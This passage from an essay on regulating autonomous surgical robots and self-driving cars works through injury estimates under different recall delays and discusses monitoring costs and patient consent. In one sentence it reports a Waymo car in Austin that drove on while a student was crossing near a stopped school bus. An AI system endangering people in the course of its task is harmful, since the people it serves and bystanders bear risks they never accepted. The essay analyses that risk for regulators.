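If 1% of lifts injure a patient and withdrawal comes 30 days after the third injury, a pilot with 20 lifts a day would injure about nine patients, while a national release with 400 a day would injure about 123. Cutting the delay to three days would reduce the national total to 15. These totals assume that surgeons recognise and report every injury, which the record of surgical robots gives little reason to expect.

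A regulator could reasonably accept more uncertainty for a small release with automatic reporting and a tested way to stop every robot quickly. The argument for accepting it is much weaker when the task is lifting a gallbladder, which a surgeon in the room could do by hand. Monitoring also costs money, and the American Hospital Association has urged the FDA not to make it overly burdensome, according to 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment managers.

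Consent also differs between surgery and driving. Hashimoto and colleagues argue that surgeons should explain what an AI system will do, what risks it adds and what the alternatives are, so a patient can refuse. In Austin, a Waymo car briefly stopped for a school bus and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. People like that student are not asked to accept the risk of an unproven update, so a road regulator has to decide for them how much uncertainty is acceptable.
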